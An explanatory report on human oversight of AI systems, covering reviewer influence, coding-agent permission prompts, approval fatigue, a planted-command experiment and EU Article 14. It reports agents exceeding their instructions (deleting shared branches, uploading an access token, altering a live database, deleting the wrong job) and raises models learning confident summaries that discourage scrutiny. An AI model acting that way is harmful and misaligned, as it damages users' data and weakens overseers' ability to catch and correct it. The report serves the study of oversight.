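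Now suppose the person sees the machine's answer first and adopts it as their own view half the time. They will accept 91% of the machine's answers, and 6% of those will be wrong. The acceptance rate has gone up, but an accepted answer is five times as likely to be wrong as before. If the person always adopts the machine's view, they will accept every answer, and 10% will be wrong, the same as if nobody had checked.

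This can happen even to careful people. A translator who skims past a bad word might catch it on a second reading, but someone whose standard has changed can reread the text carefully and approve it again. Translators who stay close to a machine draft face a milder version of this problem because they can still check the draft against the source text. If a company also trains the system on what people accept, the changed standard can carry over into the next version.

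Planted errors can't measure this kind of influence where the person's own view is the standard, because no outsider can say which suggestions are faulty. The influence can be detected only by comparison with uninfluenced judgements, such as those of a control group. An organisation could hide the machine's recommendation from its reviewers on a random tenth of cases and record what they decide. If they refuse 12% of requests unaided but only 5% when they see a recommendation to approve, the recommendation is changing about seven decisions in every hundred. Some of those changes may be improvements, so someone who has not seen the recommendations would have to judge a sample of the cases. After months with the system, reviewers may apply its standard even to the hidden cases, so the comparison should also include people who have never used it.

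## Permission prompts in coding agents: approval without checking

A coding agent writes code and can also run commands, change and delete files, and send data to other machines. Many agents ask for permission before some of these actions, and the user presses a key to approve or refuse. This looks much like accepting or dismissing a code completion, but the user is now approving an action.

### From text to actions

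A translator can change a word until the translation is delivered, but a command takes effect at once. Programmers can usually undo an edit to a file because they keep earlier versions, but they may be unable to recover a deleted database or retract a password that the agent has sent elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the company's coding agent, describes incidents inside the company in which the agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Users who put off checking the agent's work would catch mistakes like these too late.

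A user reviewing an agent's command also has less to check it against than a translator, who has the source text. The user often hasn't read the files and error messages that led to the command, and can compare it only with their own request, which may be vague. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To judge that command, the user would have to remember exactly what their job was called.

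*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes the command doesn't contain the information the user needs. Posting a report on a public website may be harmless, for instance, but not if the agent filled it with customer records it had permission to read an hour earlier. Short commands can also hide long programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

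The quickest way to continue has also changed, from rejecting to approving. In the original TransType, translators rejected a suggestion if they ignored it and kept typing. An agent's request also has no effect if nobody reads it, but the work stops until someone answers, and refusing often means explaining what to do instead. The habit of taking the quickest option, which led to blind rejections in TransType, therefore leads to blind approvals here.

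In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents' permission requests. One said that answering them defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called reading and approving each one exhausting. The resulting decline in attention as requests accumulate is usually called approval fatigue.

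### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. The agent may have been making fewer bad requests, or users may have become less careful.

Anthropic takes the 97% acceptance rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. As with translation logs, the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the requests that users refused were the dangerous ones.

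Claude Code can also write a plan before it starts a job and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands, so they are evidently reading many of the plans rather than approving them out of habit. This makes sense because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user has just been thinking about what they want. Rejecting it also wastes little work.

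But users may reject a sound plan because they have thought of another requirement or prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Measuring that would require planting mistakes in plans.

The 97% also excludes requests that users have arranged not to see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, an action that nobody looks at now goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

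*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they don't measure how often users prevented it by refusing permission.

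The 97% can also be read more favourably. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission requests and could choose more than one description of their habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves 95 harmless requests without checking and studies the five risky ones would look careless in the log, even though that is a sensible way to check.

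### The planted command

Anthropic's August report includes an experiment that tests this possibility. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

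Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). In the same study, the automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace most permission prompts blocked the large majority of the commands.

This is a very low catch rate. Radiologists in the hospital experiment caught 70% of the planted cancers, and translators working without highlights caught 44% of the serious errors in their drafts. Those tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the testers had some advantages. The command was meant to be obvious, and people normally pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated.

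The testers, however, were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion that could destroy weeks of a developer's work. Some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway because they thought the machine was disposable, and they would have been counted as having missed it. Developers may well do better on projects they care about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

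Developers let serious mistakes through in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. A model did the grading. The sample includes only flagged sessions, and the figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused, so it doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions.

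Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, and so could the rare-target effect, since people who have seen 50 harmless requests in a row may expect the next one to be harmless too. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't.

Suppose 48% of testers read carefully and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the other 52% click quickly and catch 5%. At the start, the group catches 17%. If only the quick testers get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the rate drops to 5% by then even though nobody has become tired. To separate fatigue from this change in who remains, researchers could give every tester the same number of prompts and plant a dangerous command at a random point.

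Fatigue doesn't explain most of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline in the share of dangerous commands that testers caught. They approved about 83% of these commands early on, when they should have been fresh. Taking more breaks would at best have brought the share they caught later back up to about 17%.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since a poor score for human reviewers helped its case for the automated replacement it had built. The design's main strengths are the large sample and the single planted command per person, which prevents a few careless testers from dominating the total. But an independent group should repeat the study with developers working on their own projects.

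### A higher catch rate with plainer prompts

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

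The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 60% of the actions that went too far and approved 94% of the necessary ones. Several things made their job easier than the testers'. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Participants saw only 18 prompts, seven of which they should have refused, so unwanted actions were not rare. They had also just answered questions about which actions of this kind they would want an assistant to take.

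Yan's measure also involves more judgement. The assistant had not been told to call the airport to confirm a flight, so approving the call counted as a miss. But many travellers would welcome such a call, and 88% of these participants allowed it. Only 21% allowed the assistant to announce publicly that they were travelling.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much plain wording helps. But most products don't offer it for commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Products tend to use more informative displays, such as a comparison of the old and new text, only for changes to files.

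Yan also tested whether people could make fewer decisions by setting rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% for the group that decided everything case by case.

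Part of that gap may arise because people who chose "never" saw no requests of that kind, so only the more permissive people answered them. But this can't explain why the group stopped fewer unwanted actions overall (40%), even counting automatic refusals. Writing the rules may have made participants feel already protected. They rated their control about as highly as the others did.

### Fewer, larger decisions

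*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, finds that users often have to choose between answering many prompts and trusting an automated reviewer they have little control over. Several researchers and many developers prefer a third option, in which people make fewer but larger decisions.

Checking every item can be slow and discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases.

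For coding agents, the larger decision is usually the plan. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put most of their supervision into planning so they would have less to do later. They wrote down what the agent should not do as well as what it should, and sometimes had several agents draft a plan together to expose gaps in it. Claude Code's users often reject plans, so supervision at this stage is likely to involve real checking.

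However, a plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some developers treated the plan as a faithful record of the agent's work and checked it instead of the code. Checking the plan catches a bad approach but not a departure from a good one. For example, a plan to "remove old branches" might be reasonable, but the agent might then delete the shared copies that colleagues are still using. Someone who reviews individual commands has a chance to notice this, but may not see when the whole approach is wrong.

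Graduated oversight combines the two by matching the amount of review to the risk. An agent might read files freely, present its edits for review in a batch, and stop for permission before deleting shared data or spending money. Users relax the requirements as the agent proves reliable. Practitioners already prefer something similar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, and 69% were less willing to allow deletions.

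*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often. It models a reviewer who tires with each request, and shows that a system that asks about more actions can let more harm through. The planted-command figures can illustrate this if we assume that fatigue caused the decline. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A user who has to approve all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop one every four days. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, four of which are dangerous, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones, they will stop about two every three days.

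That is nearly three times as many, but more than four dangerous actions a day would still go ahead. So making fewer requests is not enough unless people also get much better at judging the ones that remain. They might, because a fifth of the requests would now be dangerous and the user would soon learn that refusals matter.

It is also difficult to decide when an agent has earned more autonomy. If a company counts approvals as proof of reliability, an agent whose user approves everything will gain autonomy quickly. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Planted errors or an independent review of past actions would provide better evidence.

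### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tiredness is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it and know less about what is happening, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. They then approve more quickly and on weaker grounds, such as how fluent an explanation sounds. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, that model may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

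Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, and that the machine is most likely to need help in rare and difficult situations.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. The planted-command study fits their account but doesn't test it, because it followed people for a single session and skills fade over months. Some of their evidence on lost skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They present the training loop as a possibility, though training code completion on which suggestions users accept creates the same incentive. A direct test would measure how well developers spot dangerous commands before and after a year of working with agents, and compare them with developers who hadn't used them.

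The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise actions partway through a long task. The survey partly supports both views, since most practitioners say they have learned to concentrate on risky requests and a third say familiarity has made them less careful.

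Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that an explanation also takes attention to read, can be wrong, and may anchor the reader's judgement.

Their remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, reviewing related actions together, and enforcing breaks. They also recommend planting errors and giving reviewers who miss one a rest, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

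Another proposal is that the reviewer should be someone who does not benefit from approving. The person who decides whether a coding agent's command is safe is usually also waiting for the job to finish. A colleague would have less reason to hurry, but would know less about the task and would tire just as easily if the requests were as frequent.

Even when software handles routine approvals, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, because a developer who switches to manual approval for one important change will see few prompts and know why they matter. The experiment did not measure the catch rate in that situation, which could be very different from 13.6%.

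### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which says that overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
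- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

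Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. A permission prompt gives the user the power to refuse, which meets only the first of these conditions. The testers who approved the dangerous command had the power to stop it but lacked at least one of the others.

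Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate at which people must catch faults, or require anyone to measure that rate. A provider could produce a complete log of approvals, which would prove that someone had the opportunity to refuse. But the law requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that they notice faults.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally fall into either group, so Article 14 will still not cover most of the permission prompts developers see.

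The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so a standard that called for planted errors would give them a strong reason to measure how many faults their reviewers catch.
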